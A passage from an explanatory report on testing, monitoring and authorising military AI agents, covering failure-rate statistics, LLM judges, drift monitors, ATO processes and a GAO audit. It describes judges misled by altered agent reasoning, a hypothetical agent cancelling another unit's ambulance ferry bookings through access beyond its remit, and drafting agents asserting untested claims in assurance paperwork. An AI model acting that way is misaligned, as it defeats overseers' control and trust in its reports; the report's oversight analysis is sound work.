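The first three have the best prospects, as does a limited form of the fourth, in which testers measure how much runs normally vary. Even these depend on methods that are not yet mature.

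Enforced rules are probably the easiest to justify, because a program can check whether an action needs a signature, though not whether it serves the commander's intent. The bounded mission comes from self-driving cars, whose makers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A headquarters can set similar limits more easily for an agent working in a shared folder than for one used in battle, where the enemy will try to create situations the limits don't cover.

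Checking the path takes a lot of reading if each run has fifty steps. Testers can ask another language model to judge the runs, but Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark with expert labels for such judges, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. The researchers would use such judges for exploration and sorting cases, but not for certification. A judge could, for example, pick the twenty strangest runs for a person to read.

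For the harder claims, one proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests. Staff would regularly give the copy a sample of real inputs and compare its choices with those of the agent in service. A growing difference would show that memory has changed the agent's behaviour, but not that the change is bad, since the agent's notes are meant to change how it behaves. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline has the opposite weakness, because it may miss a slow decline.

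For teams of agents, testers can put a known error into one handover and trace it through the later steps. For example, they might remove a bridge's weight limit from a message and see whether any later agent asks about it.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no empirical test and mostly inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. They add that they used only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions, and engineers may follow sensible practices that manuals don't record. Many of the methods they recommend come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The paper is therefore good evidence of gaps in the public record, but it can't show how often those gaps would cause a tested military agent to fail. Its case is strongest on memory, since an agent that acts on its notes will obviously behave differently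 as the notes change.

Where evidence is missing, the researchers want each test result to have an expiry condition and a named owner. A result might expire when the supplier changes the model, when someone connects a new tool, or after a fixed number of weeks.

### What a clean test record can support

The calculation for Army Cyber Command's clean record has a general form. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

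(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a week could still fail at that rate, which would mean about ten failures a week.

To support a claim that an agent fails at most once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these take 50,000 hours. A hundred copies of the agent running at once could finish in about three weeks, if the testers can build enough different tasks. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models would leave nine days to prepare the test and study the results.

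A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If developers fix the fault, they can't count the other 299 results, because those came from the old version. They need 300 new trials without a failure to get back to 1%.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). A judge that misses half the failures doubles the bound, from 1% to 2% in this example. For the agent that confuses dates, d was zero because the practice folders couldn't reveal the mistake.

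### Why 300 trials may count as twenty

The n in the formula is the number of independent trials, and agents make it easy to count too many. Suppose testers build ten folders and run the agent 30 times on each. If an agent that handles a folder correctly once will nearly always do so again, the testers have learned about ten folders and not 300. Statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

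effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of trials in each group, and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With k = 30 and r = 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 19 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 15%.

Testers make a similar mistake when they count linked steps as separate trials. Six runs of fifty steps contain 300 steps, but if the agent chooses the wrong plan at step 5 of a run, the error carries into the other 45. The tester therefore has six trials. If all six succeed, the tester still can't rule out a 39% failure rate at 95% confidence, using the exact formula (the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs). Richard and colleagues warn that linked errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is, even when the estimate itself is usable.

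If testers wipe an agent's memory before each trial, the trials are comparable but only show how the agent behaves on its first day. However many they run, these trials won't reveal whether old notes start to mislead the agent after two months. If the testers keep the memory, something the agent stores in one trial can affect every later one. They could instead run 60 separate agents through two simulated months each. This would test memory much better, but it would count as only 60 trials, so even if no agent failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5%.

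New tools and new situations are harder still, because they fall outside the trials altogether. Let u be the share of tasks in service that involve something the tests left out. In the worst case the agent fails all of these, so the bound on its overall failure rate is:

(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 2%, even 300,000 clean trials give a bound of just over 2%, and more trials of the same kind would hardly lower it. A headquarters could lower it more by reducing u, using software to restrict the agent to the tools and folders that testers covered. The bound is therefore most useful when the mission is limited and the rules are enforced.

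Small tests are still useful. Thirty varied trials can easily reveal an agent that fails one time in five, since such an agent would have only about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But tests this small can't justify letting an agent cancel ambulance bookings without review.

### Authority to operate when the software changes

An ATO applies to a particular system, with listed software, connections, security controls and known risks. When administrators change something on the list, security staff decide whether the official has to review the system again. This works fairly well for a mail server, which behaves the same way until somebody updates it.

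An agent's stored notes can change its behaviour without changing any entry on that list, and Richard and colleagues point out that current practice wouldn't call for a new test then. Freezing the notes would solve the problem, but the officer on the morning watch may need what the agent learned overnight.

Continuous authorisation is the Pentagon's alternative to repeated one-off approvals. An authorising official approves a team's way of building and monitoring software, and the team can then release updates without a new authorisation to operate (ATO) each time. A Pentagon memo from February 2022 set three conditions: continuous monitoring of security controls, active cyber defence and a secure software supply chain. Continuous authorisation suits agents better than a review every few years, because staff may spot a problem within hours and the official can withdraw permission.

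Monitoring has to cover what an agent does as well as its security, because an agent with all its security patches, valid credentials and a clean supply chain can still send out last month's plan. Richard and colleagues find that monitoring is more mature for data than for agents' behaviour. Continuous authorisation should therefore also track measures such as rejected drafts, blocked tool calls and differences from the frozen copy. If these pass a set level, the agent should lose its permissions until someone has investigated.

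New Pentagon rules for AI-assisted software development partly address this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that they took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test software, and include these records in the program's evidence. If a model is later found to repeatedly leave a certain flaw in code, a security officer could use the records to find the affected programs. The records would be less useful for an agent whose notes change while its code stays the same.

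Test policy in general has been slow to adapt. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes an earlier audit of weapons testing, which found that most policies didn't fully reflect the repeated testing and steady user feedback that leading companies rely on. The policies for buying software came closer to doing so. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

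### Agents that draft the paperwork

Getting an authorization to operate (ATO) can take up to two years, by which time the software may be out of date. The Pentagon is therefore piloting AI agents that automate parts of the process. Edwards quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said in June that generative AI could do many compliance tasks for which people now "type out massive pages of documents every time".

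He has a good case. Much of this paperwork repeats earlier paperwork, and engineers who spend months on it aren't testing anything during that time. People also copy old paragraphs without checking them, so having a human author doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The danger is that one agent treats another's text as evidence. Suppose a drafting agent writes that the folder agent "cannot permanently delete files". It takes this from the design document, which a different agent wrote from a developer's brief request. A third agent then summarises the package for the official and reports that the two documents agree. The claim now appears three times in the assurance case, which makes the package look more complete, but nobody has tested whether the folder agent can permanently delete a file.

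A drafting agent may also fill a gap with whatever such documents usually contain. If most packages state that staff test backups every month, the agent may write the same about an office that has never tested one.

The Pentagon could avoid this problem and keep most of the time savings by letting the agent write the description but requiring each factual claim to link to something that no language model wrote, such as a server settings file or the log of a deletion test. An ordinary program could reject any claim without a link, and a person could open a random tenth of the links. This rule is especially important because the January strategy memo lists ATOs among the obstacles to speed, so staff will be under pressure to accept a neat package.

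### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers selected projects; officials put the total at 378 in February. GAO lists agentic AI and automatic target recognition among the cases it examined, but "agentic AI" is a broad label, so the agent or agents may not have been language models acting on files or networks.

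GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives some of the answers:

- Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.
- Four said that its requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) is more specific and reports that none of the requirements in these four cases matched the tenets.
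- Six said their teams had identified risks in using it in operations.

The answer about monitoring is the most worrying for agents, because their test results go out of date once they are in use. The answer about risks is arguably good news, because it means six teams had looked for risks and found some. We can't estimate a rate for all 378 projects from the ten selected, some of which were at an early stage. The published totals also don't show how the official in charge of the agentic project answered.

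The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such projects, had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council where different parts of the department could share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter.

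The 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, which have their own testers, so three people aren't the only ones checking 378 projects. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's main recommendations, to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But a GAO representative confirmed that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October.

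Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", so a project that ignores them may not break any binding rule. GAO also notes that the January strategy changed the emphasis of "responsible AI", which now includes using models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses. That may be a reasonable contracting policy, but it doesn't help determine whether an agent works.

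### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's best-known binding rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive does not cover autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

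Because of this exclusion, ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned agent for attacking opponents' networks, would seem to fall outside the directive even though it is meant to do damage. So would an agent that disconnects a server during a firefight. An agent that tidies folders isn't a weapon, so the directive wouldn't apply to it anyway.

In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's new capabilities. His memo also calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update of the definitions, which people still interpret differently. The directive's update could easily fix the weapons definitions without changing how cyber agents are treated. It would be better to state which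 approval rule applies to an agent that can cut off or damage a network, even if that rule belongs in a separate document.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April revision to targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true for now, since the revision's new chapter is about the future. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on such systems but doesn't supply them.

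Congress has also paid more attention to weapons than to office and network agents. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons, but these would not cover an agent that deletes a live database. The 2026 act is more relevant because it requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for assessing them. A framework for models will still miss many of the failures described here unless it also covers tools, memory and permissions.

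The United Kingdom has a broader rule in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, which applies to AI across defence and not only to weapons. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. This gives staff someone to contact about a faulty agent, but the officer will still depend on the same immature tests as everyone else.

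### Who answers for an agent's act

An agent can't face a court martial or pay compensation. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including what they do with software. Within the force, responsibility for an agent's actions has to rest with people, and it may be spread over many of them.

Several people answer for the agent that cancelled another unit's ferry bookings for two ambulances. The brigade commander answers for the decision to use it, and the administrator who gave it rights over another unit's bookings answers for that access. The official who signed the ATO accepted the risks in the package, but the package may have covered only trucks, and someone may have connected the ferry system later. The developers answer for faults in the program. Under the September rules, MeriTalk reports, development teams remain fully accountable for code that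 AI wrote or changed. The model's supplier may have to provide the Pentagon with a repair under its contract, but it can't take over the commander's duties.

Each of these people could truthfully say that someone else made the decisive mistake. Military Times reported that Congressman Don Bacon said at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to spell out who handles which AI tasks, a recommendation it had made before.

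It would be unfair to blame the duty sergeant just because he was the last person near the screen. He had no say in the agent's permissions and may never have seen its test results. A commander who ignored a warning about the ferry system deserves much more blame than one who relied on a test report that left that warning out.

A short record, signed before the agent starts work, would settle much of this. It could name the agent's owner, list the systems the agent may change, and state which test results support that access and when those results expire. Anyone who later connects a new system would have to sign for it too. If the record has no entry for the ferry system, the agent should never have been able to cancel the ambulances' places, and investigators can ask who connected it.
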